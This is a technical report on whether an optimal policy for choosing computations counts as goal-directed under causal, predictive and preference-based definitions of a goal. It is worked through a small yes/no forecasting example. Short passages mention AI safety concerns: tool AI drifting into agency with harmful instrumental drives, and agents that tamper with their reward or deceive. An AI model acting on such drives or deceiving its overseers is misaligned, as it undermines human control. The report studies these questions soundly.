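# Testing whether an optimal policy for choosing computations is goal-directed

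## What it means to choose computations, and to have a goal

A computation-selection policy is a rule for deciding which computation a reasoner with limited time should do next, and when it should stop and answer. Computer scientists study such rules under the name rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about how to reason. They weigh the time each further step takes against how much it is likely to improve the answer. Given the possible steps, the time each takes and the value of a good answer, one can define the best rule and, in small cases, compute it exactly. That rule solves a maximisation problem, so it seems to have a goal. Whether it does, and what the goal would be about, depends on which of several formal definitions of a goal one uses.

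### Why a reasoner rations its thinking

A chess program picks its move by looking ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so the program can examine only a small fraction of it. Classical programs searched the tree in a fixed order to a fixed depth, skipping branches that could not affect the result. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is wasteful, because the program may follow a hopeless or entirely predictable line to great depth when the same effort on other lines would have led it to a better move. The program therefore faces two kinds of decision. The object-level decision is which move to play. The metalevel decision, which recurs after every step of the search, is which line to examine next, or whether to stop and move.

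A human forecaster is in the same position. Suppose a client asks whether a company made a profit last quarter. The accounts exist, but the company has not released them. The forecaster can look up shipping records, run a model of the company's sales, or think harder about what a rival's results imply. Each of these takes an hour, and eventually anything another hour could add to the forecast is worth less than the hour itself.

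People seem to be fairly good at choosing computations. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) looked at over 12 million online games. For each position, they used a chess engine to estimate how much better a move chosen by deep search would be than one chosen by shallow search. Players spent longer on positions where deep search helped more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Russek and colleagues note that players need not explicitly weigh costs and benefits to behave this way, since a rule of thumb could approximate the result. Similarly, an artificial reasoner can follow a rule that perfectly fits a cost-benefit calculation without performing one.

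### How choosing computations became a decision problem

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, had argued by the 1950s that real decision-makers lack the time and computing power for perfect rationality and settle for options that are good enough. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the field back to him. But this idea doesn't specify how much effort to spend before settling, a question that a different line of work answered.

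In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information, which can be used to work out how much a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Two years later Matheson applied the idea to analysis and computation. He treated the result of a calculation as unknown until someone has done the calculation, and valued it as one would value a seismic survey. A survey gives an oil company information it had no way to deduce, whereas a chess program that searches another thousand positions finds only what already followed from the rules of chess and the position on the board. I. J. Good, a British statistician, independently proposed the same idea in 1968 for controlling search in chess. He later coined "Type II rationality" for agents that take into account the resources that deciding uses and solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act.

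Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into working programs. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats the steps of a search as decisions in the same sense as actions in the world. On their account, a step has value only through its effect on the move the program eventually plays, so a step that could not change the move is worth nothing, however much it might reveal. To keep the calculations manageable, they valued each step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general, because changing the choice of move often takes two or three steps, none of which would change it alone. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation of positions, while examining significantly fewer of them. By 1991 they had also formulated the full problem, in which a step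 can be worth taking because of the later steps it makes worthwhile.

A computation is an unusual kind of action, which matters later in this report. Hay and colleagues contrast choosing computations with the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must play them to find the good ones. Each pull is a real action that costs money. In metareasoning the trials are simulations, and the time needed to simulate a move usually has nothing to do with how good the move is. A chess program that simulates a disastrous queen sacrifice loses a little time but not its queen. A metalevel policy must also determine when to stop, whereas the bandit problem has no natural end.

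Working out the best way to choose computations itself takes a lot of computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Select Computations*, call optimal selection computationally intractable, and practical systems approximate it. The optimal policy is therefore mostly an ideal, but it is still the right thing to examine first, because any goal found in a poor approximation might be a product of its flaws.

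### The vocabulary

A computation is an internal step that uses resources and may change what the reasoner believes, such as a simulation, a lookup or a line of reasoning. The reasoner's belief state is the set of probabilities it holds given the computations it has run so far. Computations give evidence about a hidden fact, such as whether a company made a profit, but do not change that fact. When the reasoner stops, it gives an answer, which can be a statement or an act such as a chess move, and receives a payoff that depends on both the answer and the hidden fact. The policy, which the literature calls a metalevel policy, is the rule for choosing, in each belief state, whether to stop or which computation to run next.

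The choice of computations can be modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice in stages. At each stage the decision-maker picks an action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each transition brings a reward, which can be negative. In the metalevel decision problem, the states are belief states and the actions are computations and stopping. The total reward is the payoff on stopping minus a penalty for the computing done.

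One small example can illustrate most of the argument. The hidden fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each computation returns "yes" or "no", is right 80 per cent of the time independently of the others, and carries a small penalty. A reasoner who starts out 50 per cent confident that the answer is "yes" becomes 80 per cent confident after one "yes". If the next computation returns "no", the reasoner is back at 50 per cent and has incurred two penalties.

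The fact that a policy maximises a reward does not by itself settle whether the policy is directed at what the reward measures. Whoever sets up the problem specifies the reward, and the optimal policy is the one that scores highest by it. But that policy can be a short table listing the probabilities at which to run another computation and those at which to stop and say "yes". The table contains no payoffs, so someone could follow it without knowing what a correct answer is worth, or even that correct answers are worth anything.

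### Four things the policy might be directed at

Suppose all the same that the policy is directed at something. There are at least four candidates, and the forecaster can illustrate each.

- Its own belief. The forecaster likes being sure and will pay for certainty even when no answer depends on it.
- The correctness of its answer. The forecaster wants the answer to match the accounts, whichever way the accounts turn out.
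- Which answer it gives. The forecaster would sooner say "profit", perhaps because clients enjoy hearing it. This could show in the choice of computations alone, with no lie told at any point: the forecaster stops as soon as the evidence leans towards profit, and keeps calling for another look when it leans towards loss.
- The hidden fact or later events. The forecaster wants the company to have made a profit, or wants the share price to rise once the forecast is out.

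Wanting a correct answer is different from wanting the hidden fact to turn out a particular way, even though whether an answer is correct depends on the fact. A forecaster paid for accuracy earns as much from correctly forecasting a loss as from correctly forecasting a profit, and so has no reason to hope for either. A forecaster might also prefer a particular answer as a means to another end, such as saying "profit" to move the share price.

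Belief and correctness are harder to distinguish. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) distinguishes valuing what an agent learns from valuing what happens in the world, and explains that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility values information only because it improves decisions. In active inference, a theory of action that grew out of neuroscience, the agent values information directly. The two kinds of agent can behave alike for long periods. A finding that the policy "has a goal" is therefore incomplete without a statement of which of the four the goal concerns. Under a single definition of a goal, the policy may have a goal concerning one of them but not another.

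### Five kinds of definition

The definitions of having a goal fall into five families. The first is based on causal influence and uses a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. The decision-maker has a control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect the utility by affecting that variable.

A second family is based on whether behaviour adapts when the mechanisms of the world change. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat signals for more heat, but the signal runs the air conditioner and cools the room further. A system that pursued the temperature in a fuller sense would reverse its signal once it learned about the new wiring.

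Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures, in bits or nats, how much better a hypothesised goal predicts a policy than random choice does.

A fourth family builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The stance is useful when this is easier than the alternatives, so a goal has to explain the system better than, for example, a description of its mechanism does, and not just better than random choice. The essay *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* includes cats and countries among the things that qualify. Levine finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, but agrees with the sceptics that a calculator's goal belongs solely to the person using it. One could say the same of a computation-selection policy, since somebody else wrote its payoffs.

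The last family of definitions requires a preference between outcomes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to give high probability to the labels it observes does not qualify, but it would if its designers gave one class double weight.

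These families can disagree even about simple devices. Assuming that a normally wired thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behavior very well, but the assumption fails as soon as the heater is replaced with an air conditioner.

### Predictors without goals

The question arises because some researchers have long hoped to get the benefits of very capable AI without the dangers of a system that pursues its own aims. Holden Karnofsky proposed an early version of this, "tool AI", using Google Maps as the model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Fornasiere and colleagues, at the research organisation LawZero, make this idea more precise. They hold that understanding, however deep and broad, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. In their account, agency has three components: affordances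 (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. They aim to build a predictor with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

Such a predictor still has finite computing power, so it cannot follow every implication of what it has learned and needs some way to select which ones to follow. It could use the same steps for every question, but that would waste computation, as Hay and colleagues describe in classical chess programs. To avoid the waste, it needs a policy that responds to what it has found so far, and the best such policy maximises expected utility minus a penalty for the computation used. Karnofsky distinguished a tool, which calculates the best action and displays it, from an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out. But an efficient tool already chooses computational steps and carries them out while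 it calculates.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes this central to a case against tool AI. Branwen sorts "kinds of agentiness" by level. The innermost level is actions internal to a computation: which parts of an input to process, what to keep in memory, and how long to go on computing. Neural networks already do these things. Attention mechanisms let a network concentrate on the parts of a sentence or image that matter, and adaptive computation lets it spend longer on hard cases. Further levels include choosing training examples, designing the network, and finally experimenting in the outside world. Branwen sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and argues that a system does better the more of them it can model and control. Because the same learning methods work at every level, people who want a better tool will keep making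 it more like an agent.

If that is right, choosing computations is already the beginning of agency. But most of the evidence in the essay supports the claim that systems that choose their computations get better results, and we can learn little from it about what the choices are directed at. Branwen briefly remarks that a very intelligent tool might, in "planning how to plan", discover harmful instrumental drives, meaning subgoals such as acquiring resources that help with almost any aim. Branwen thought this mostly theoretical until the language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents. But imitating the agents in training text is different from deciding how long to compute.

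The opposing view is that choosing computations concerns only knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues do not discuss this choice separately, but their scheme has a place for it. They define intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of abilities such as learning, memory and inference, and picking the right computation at the right moment looks like a plain case of efficient inference. The choice would then belong to intelligence, the pillar they want to build up, and would involve no preference about the world. They add that their system would have no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world. Given two theories that fit all past observations equally well, it would average over them and seek no new experiment. This claim covers experiments, but it does not obviously cover an extra hour of simulation, which also resolves uncertainty without changing the outside world.

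Branwen counts the act of choosing as agency, regardless of its purpose. Fornasiere and colleagues count only a preference between outcomes in the environment, and their definition leaves it unclear whether "my answer was correct" is such an outcome.

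## Writing down a computation-selection problem and solving it

Hay and colleagues define a computation-selection problem in two steps. The first describes the reasoner's uncertainty about the utility of each of several acts, which lies between 0 and 1, and about the result of each computation it could run. A joint probability distribution covers the utilities and the results, so learning a result can change the acts' expected utilities. In the hidden-fact example, the acts are answering "yes" and answering "no". The right answer has utility 1 and the wrong one 0, and each computation returns the right answer with probability 0.8.

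The second step turns this into a Markov decision process.

- A state is the sequence of results so far, and the process starts with an empty sequence.
- In each state the reasoner either runs an available computation or stops.
- Running a computation costs a fixed positive amount c and adds a result to the sequence. The chance of each result is its probability given the earlier ones.
- Stopping ends the process and pays the highest expected utility among the acts, given the results so far.

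Callaway and colleagues use belief states where Hay and colleagues use sequences of results. The difference is mostly notational, because the results determine the beliefs. In the hidden-fact example, a "yes" result is four times as likely when the fact is "yes" as when it is "no" (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' rule each "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by four and each "no" divides them by four. Only the lead matters, which is the number of results for one answer minus the number for the other. For example, "yes, no, yes" produces the same belief as a single "yes". The leading answer has a probability of 4/5 with a lead of one, 16/17 with a lead of two, and 64/65 with a lead of three.

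### Solving the hidden-fact example

Let each computation cost 0.05. A reasoner that answers at once is guessing, and earns 0.5 on average.

The policy should stop computing once one answer leads by three. The leading answer is then right with probability 64/65, so complete certainty would add only about 0.015, which is less than the penalty for one computation. "Yes" and "no" are interchangeable in this problem, so the best rule treats them alike. That leaves four candidates: answer at once, or compute until one answer leads by one, two or three.

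For a lead of two, we can group the computations in pairs. Both results in a pair are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. They disagree with probability 0.32, which returns the reasoner to 50 per cent. Each pair therefore ends the process with probability 0.68, so the process takes 1/0.68 pairs on average, or 50/17 (about 2.94) computations. The final answer is right with probability 0.64/0.68, which is 16/17.

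A lead of three needs a different calculation. Each computation moves the lead towards the truth by 0.6 on average (0.8 minus 0.2). When the process ends, the lead is three towards the truth with probability 64/65 and three away from it with probability 1/65, an average of about 2.91 towards the truth. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives an average of about 4.85 computations.

| Rule | Probability of a right answer | Average computations | Average cost | Net value |
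|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Lead of one | 0.800 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| Lead of two | 0.941 | 2.94 | 0.147 | 0.794 |
| Lead of three | 0.985 | 4.85 | 0.242 | 0.742 |

The optimal policy is to compute until one answer leads by two and then give that answer. This policy stays optimal for any penalty between about 0.023 and 0.073 for each computation.

This policy can run indefinitely. It performs more than ten computations when the first five pairs all disagree, which has probability 0.32 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 300. Such a run costs more than the 0.5 that certainty would have been worth at the start. Hay and colleagues give a similar example, modelled on a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, to refute the intuition that an optimal reasoner never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. Carrying on is still correct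 because, after a disagreeing pair, the reasoner has the same beliefs and options as at the start and can't recover what it has already spent, so computing is as worthwhile as it was then.

### What holds for every such problem

Hay and colleagues prove several results that apply to any problem of this form. One gives the value of a policy:

value = E[highest expected utility among the acts on stopping] − c × E[number of computations]

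Here E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. Two policies therefore have the same value if they end with equally good answers after the same average number of computations, regardless of which computations they ran or what they found on the way.

A second result bounds how much an optimal policy computes on average. Stopping immediately is always an option, so an optimal policy can't do worse than that. Its average spending on computation therefore cannot exceed the average improvement in its answer. That improvement in turn cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning all the utilities for free before choosing. Dividing by c gives the bound:

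average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c

In the hidden-fact example, perfect information raises the payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the bound is 0.5/0.05, or 10 computations. The optimal policy uses 2.94 on average. The bound also implies that an optimal policy eventually stops with probability one, even when no fixed number of steps is always enough.

Some problems do have a fixed limit on how many computations the optimal policy runs. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an act with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation of the uncertain act succeeds with that unknown probability. As simulations accumulate, each new one shifts the estimate less, until another is not worth running. The optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 computations. In the hidden-fact example, two opposite results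 cancel exactly, however many came before them, so the next result can always matter as much as the first did.

### The value of a computation

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the final choice from running a given computation and then continuing optimally, minus the expected total cost of that computation and any that follow. The optimal policy runs the computation with the highest VOC and stops when no computation has a positive VOC. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes an early practical system that used an expected value of computation to control its own inference in a high-stakes medical setting.

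In the hidden-fact example, the first computation has a VOC of 0.794 − 0.5 = 0.294. The 0.794 includes a deduction of 0.05 for that computation, so after one result the rest of the process is worth 0.794 + 0.05 = 0.844. Stopping there would yield 0.8, so a second computation has a VOC of 0.044. At a lead of two, another computation has a VOC of −0.040, so the reasoner stops.

Calculating the VOC requires knowing how to continue optimally, which is the original problem. The usual shortcut is Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption, which values each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call the resulting rule the myopic policy. In the hidden-fact example, it goes wrong at the second step. When one answer leads by one result, the next result agrees with probability 0.68, raising the reasoner's confidence to 16/17, or disagrees, lowering it to 1/2. The expected confidence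 is 0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 1/2 = 0.8, the same as before. A second result can produce a tie but cannot put the other answer ahead, so it has no immediate value and lowers the net payoff by 0.05. The myopic policy therefore stops after one computation, with a net payoff of 0.75.

Looking two steps ahead fixes this. A reasoner with a lead of one can plan to run another computation, stop if the result agrees, and run one more if it disagrees. That plan is worth 0.83, more than the 0.8 from stopping immediately.

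Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy can stop too early but never computes when the optimal policy would stop. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop gathering observations, explains that if computing once and then stopping beats stopping now, the best way of continuing does too, because it is at least as good as computing once and then stopping.

If the myopic policy would stop in the current state and in every state that further computing could lead to, the optimal policy also stops in the current state. The hidden-fact example never meets this condition, because a run of contrary results can bring the reasoner from any lead back to a tie, where the myopic policy computes.

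### A version with at most three computations

Capping the number of computations makes the example finite, so one can solve it by working backwards from the last step. The cap also makes maximum entropy goal-directedness easier to compute, because it limits the number of decisions in a run.

Suppose the cap is three computations, with the same cost of 0.05 each. The reasoner must answer after three results. After two, it has either a lead of two or a tie. With a lead of two, a third result cannot change the answer, so it stops, with an expected value of 0.941. With a tie, it can guess for 0.5 or compute once more for 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so it computes. After the first result, it can stop for 0.8 or continue for −0.05 + 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.83, so it continues. The first computation also costs 0.05, so the whole process has an expected value of 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78.

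The policy is therefore to take the best of three, stopping after two if they agree. It is right with probability 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896 and uses 2.32 computations on average. Always running all three would be equally accurate at a cost of 0.15, for a net value of 0.746, slightly worse than running just one. So the policy does better than a single computation only because it stops when the first two results agree.

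### How hard the general problem is

This example is easy because the lead, a single small number, summarizes everything the reasoner has learned. With many acts and many kinds of computation, there may be no such summary, and the best next computation can depend on the whole history.

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied three simplified problems that most real systems would have to handle. In one, a newspaper company must divide a few hours of computing among delivery routes in several cities, and already knows exactly how much each extra hour would save on each route. This problem is still NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of difficult problems that have no known fast method. Deciding which of several acts to evaluate is at least as hard (NP-hard), even when each evaluation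 takes a single step with two possible results. Choosing tests to determine the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

In their example of the last problem, a robot stands at a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on what it hears. The best first step depends on how many steps will follow, which the single-step assumption ignores.

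These results concern a limited number of computations, and Conitzer and Sandholm left open what happens when each computation instead reduces the reasoner's payoff. Pandora's box problem, from economics, covers part of that gap. A searcher faces closed boxes with prizes of unknown value and pays a fee to open each one. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that if the searcher may only take a prize from an opened box, the optimal rule is simply to score each box separately and open the boxes in order of score. A reasoner that stops under the definition of Hay and colleagues has more freedom, since it may choose an act it has never examined. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that this freedom makes the optimal policy NP-hard to compute when fees differ between boxes. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) builds on that result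 by showing that one can quickly check how much a proposed order of opening the boxes is worth, so the problem is NP-complete. Both papers also gave polynomial-time methods that come as close to the optimum as one likes, though they take longer as the tolerance shrinks.

A small example from Hay and colleagues shows that scoring each act separately can't always identify the best computation. One act is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Looking at either uncertain act subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. The reasoner should look at the first act if the known act is worth 0, and at the second if the known act is worth 1. Separate scores can't produce this reversal, because changing the known act's value doesn't change the scores of the other two.

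*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that, for an agent that alternates between planning and acting, deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than running the planning algorithm to completion. But the construction may require running the algorithm to completion, which rationing computation was meant to avoid. Deciding what to compute also takes time, and the agent would have to ration that time too, which leads to an infinite regress.

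Because these problems are so hard to solve exactly, the one-step rule is still used. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies it inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. The network can refine each prediction up to four times, and it continues as long as the estimated improvement from one more refinement exceeds a threshold.

Callaway and colleagues estimate VOC from quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit of computing optimally should be at least the benefit of one computation and at most the benefit of perfect information. Their estimate is a weighted average of these two bounds and the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that the computation bears on, minus a weighted cost. They tune the weights by trying them on many simulated problems. In one test, which resembles the hidden-fact example, a reasoner considers up to 29 pieces of evidence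 before predicting whether a share price will rise or fall. The tuned policy came within 5.2 per cent of the optimum at every cost they tried, and on average scored 20 per cent above the one-step rule. When the reasoner had to choose among two to five options, the policy reached 99.1 per cent of the optimum.

These are small problems, chosen partly because an exact solution was available for comparison. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, object that the quantities in this method take considerable time to calculate and that the method has not scaled beyond small planning problems. They instead train a neural network to control a planner, since a trained network takes little computation to run. They also report that no generally applicable exact algorithm exists. The hidden-fact example avoids these difficulties,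 so the policy being tested is truly optimal.

### The modeller's choices

Before solving a computation-selection problem, one has to decide what to include in it. Some of these decisions don't change the optimal policy but still affect what one can conclude about its goals.

The modeller's most obvious choice is the payoff for stopping. In the hidden-fact example, a right answer earns 1. A modeller could instead ask for a probability and use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that under this score the one-step value of a computation, before its cost, equals the information it gives about the hidden fact. The second computation had no one-step value when only the right answer counted, but under the logarithmic score it is immediately worthwhile. It gives about 0.13 nats of information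 on average, which exceeds its cost of 0.05 if one nat counts as one unit of payoff.

Outside that special case, a reasoner that maximises information can choose an option worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the alternative. Tuisov describes a choice between learning the result of a fair coin toss that hardly matters and learning about an unlikely event that matters a great deal. The reasoner picks the coin toss because it carries more information.

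The reward for stopping could also be either the expected utility of the answer or its actual utility. Under the definition of Hay and colleagues, a reasoner that stops at a lead of two receives 16/17 whether or not its answer is right. If the reward were the actual utility, it would receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Callaway and colleagues note that the two rewards have the same average if the reasoner's model is unbiased, so the choice between them doesn't affect the optimal policy here, even though expected utility depends only on what the reasoner believes and not on whether the answer is right.

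The modeller must also decide whether the policy chooses the answer. Hay and colleagues, like Callaway and colleagues, provide a single stop action and assume that the best answer given the belief follows automatically, so the policy controls only how much to compute. Tuisov uses a separate rule to turn the results into an answer. One could also give the policy two stop actions, "stop and say yes" and "stop and say no". An optimal policy behaves identically in all of these versions, but a bad one doesn't. For example, a reasoner that has a lead of two and picks among its actions at random is right 16/17 of the time when it stops if there is one stop action, but only half the time if there are two. The result of any test that compares the policy with random choice therefore depends on this decision. The decision also affects whether it makes sense to ask if the policy prefers one answer to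 the other, since a policy with a single stop action can favour an answer only by choosing when to stop.

Finally, the modeller chooses how to penalise or constrain computation. Tuisov distinguishes a penalty per computation, a fixed budget, and a requirement to continue until the answer is provably correct. The hidden-fact example has no solution under the third, because results that are each 80 per cent reliable never amount to proof, however many there are. With a fixed budget and no penalty, there is no reason to stop early. If the budget is three, stopping after two results that agree is as good as running the third computation, so there are several optimal policies. A budget of two is no better than a budget of one, because the second result can only agree with the first or produce a tie.

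The cost of a computation can also depend on circumstances. Lin gives the examples of a drone that has to work against gravity while it thinks and a Mars rover that plans while a sandstorm approaches. Budd and colleagues consider a robot in a radioactive building, which does best to stop and plan where the radiation is low. In such problems the state has to include the reasoner's surroundings as well as its beliefs, and the best policy depends on both. The definition of Hay and colleagues excludes this because every computation has the same cost c, whatever the hidden fact and whatever the result. If computations took longer when the true answer was "no", the net payoff would depend directly on the fact as well as on whether the answer matched it. With a flat cost, the optimal policy in the hidden-fact example has an average net payoff of 0.794 whether the fact is "yes" or "no".

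## Drawing the causal diagram: what the choice of computations can influence

The optimal policy in the hidden-fact example earns the same whichever way the fact turns out, but the causal definitions of a goal start from what a decision can affect and which of those effects change the decision-maker's utility. A causal influence diagram represents this as a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. The decision-maker maximises the total of the utilities, which have no arrows leading out of them. An arrow into a chance variable or a utility means causal influence, while an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the value of that variable when deciding.

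*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining causal graphs of this sort with game theory. Researchers have since used these models to study agents that tamper with their own reward, recommendation systems that polarise their users, and AI systems that deceive.

A graph alone doesn't give the values of its variables, so Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, add a function for every variable except the decision and put all the randomness into independent noise terms. The noise and the policy together then determine every other variable.

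### The diagram of the hidden-fact example

The example needs seven variables: the policy (the decision), the hidden fact, the results, the belief on stopping, the answer, the payoff and the cost. The payoff and the cost are both utilities, with the cost counted as negative. The arrows are:

- fact → results
- policy → belief, and results → belief
- belief → answer
- answer → payoff, and fact → payoff
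- policy → cost, and results → cost

The last arrow is there because the results determine when the policy stops, and so how much it spends.

The diagram has no arrow from the policy to the results, where a result is what a computation would return if the reasoner ran it. This matches the definition that Hay and colleagues give, in which each computation is a random variable that has a value whether or not anyone observes it. The policy chooses how many computations to run, and that affects the reasoner's belief.

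The diagram also treats the whole policy as one decision, although the reasoner decides again after every result. The usual definition of a control incentive covers only a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. One is to hold every decision but one fixed, and the other is to choose the rules for all the steps at once. The second works when there is only one decision-maker, but you can no longer tell which step an incentive belongs to. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends part of the theory to several decisions but leaves control incentives to future work.

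### Control incentives

Carey and colleagues introduced their definition to fix an earlier one, under which a chess program had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program couldn't cause it. Their example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. The lecturer's decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer can't change it and so has no control incentive on illness.

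A control incentive on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to a utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which calls these instrumental control incentives, shows that this graphical test is sound and complete. It is sound because no choice of numbers can produce the incentive without such a path, and complete because some choice of numbers does produce it whenever the path exists. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, and one still has to check the numbers in the particular case.

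To check for a control incentive, imagine two copies of the decision. The first affects the world only through the variable in question, and the second affects it through everything else. There is a control incentive if changing the first copy alone changes expected utility. In the hidden-fact example, the optimal policy computes until one answer leads by two, which gives an expected utility of 0.794. Suppose the first copy switches to "answer at once" while the second keeps to the optimal policy.

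| Variable | On a path from policy to utility? | Expected utility after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | 0.353 |
| Answer | Yes | 0.353 |
| Cost | Yes | 0.941 |
| Results | No | 0.794 |
| Hidden fact | No | 0.794 |

In the first two rows, the reasoner incurs the cost of 2.94 computations and then guesses. In the third, it benefits from the computations without incurring their cost. In the last two, nothing changes, because the policy doesn't affect the results or the fact. The optimal policy therefore has a control incentive on its belief, its answer and its cost, and on nothing else in the diagram so far.

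The diagram doesn't yet include correctness, but we can add it as a variable that is "true" when the answer equals the fact, with arrows from both and an arrow to the payoff. The path policy → belief → answer → correctness → payoff then gives the policy a control incentive on correctness, even though it has none on the fact. Changing either the answer or the fact could make the two match, just as a forecaster could fit the forecast to the accounts or falsify the accounts to fit the forecast. In this diagram, the policy can influence only the answer. An arrow from the answer or the computing to the fact would let it influence the fact too, a case that a later section covers.

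A control incentive on the answer also doesn't show which answer the policy favours, if any, because the incentive is defined for a variable and not for a particular value of it.

### Knowing the fact and controlling it

The fact still matters to the policy for its value of information. A variable has this value if the decision-maker could do better by seeing it before deciding. The graphical test is whether a path can carry information from the variable to a utility, given what the decision-maker already sees. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them (wet ground is evidence of rain), so this test is easier to pass. The fact passes because it has an arrow to the payoff.

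Suppose the policy could depend on the fact, while the belief still came from the results alone and the answer from the belief. The policy could then compute until the results favoured the truth by one, and stop. This takes about 1.67 computations on average (1 divided by 0.6), which lowers the net value by 0.083. The answer is then always right, and the net value is 0.917, compared with 0.794 when the policy can't depend on the fact. Seeing the fact is therefore worth about 0.123, and would be worth more if the reasoner could simply announce it.

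Controlling the fact would also have value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) quotes a definition of the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to set a variable in the best way. Whether a wizard set the fact to "yes" or "no", the policy could take the setting into account and would gain the same 0.123. The whole value of controlling the fact is therefore the value of knowing it, and the policy has no reason to prefer one setting over the other. The policy also cannot influence the fact, so it has no "control incentive" in the 2019 paper's sense. The paper reserves that term for variables the agent can influence within the model, because an incentive should predict behaviour, whereas a value need not.

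Carey and colleagues define a related concept, the response incentive. A decision has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the decision. The definition has to be applied to a single step, such as the choice after two results. The optimal policy stops if the results agree and continues if they don't, so the decision has a response incentive on the results. The graph would also allow one on the fact, since the fact causes the results. But if the fact is flipped and each computation stays as right or wrong as it was, both results flip. They still agree or disagree as before, and the decision stays the same, because when to stop depends on how well the evidence agrees and not on which answer it supports.

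### Intention

Control incentives concern what an optimal policy can gain or lose through a variable, whereas a definition of intention concerns why the agent chose one policy over another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he foresaw that he would.

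The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π′ that it could have followed. Take some outcomes that π produces, in some settings of the noise, and guarantee them under π′ as well. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcomes guaranteed

and if no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. The second condition removes side effects.

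Ward and colleagues assume a single decision and variables with finitely many values, so the version of the example with at most three computations fits best. Its optimal policy, the best of three, is right with probability 0.896 and has a net value of 0.78. The alternative is to guess at once by tossing a coin, which has a value of 0.5. If the guesser were guaranteed the answers the optimal policy would have given, it would be right with probability 0.896 without computing anything, so its value would be 0.896, which is higher than 0.78. Getting those answers is therefore a sufficient reason to compute instead of guessing.

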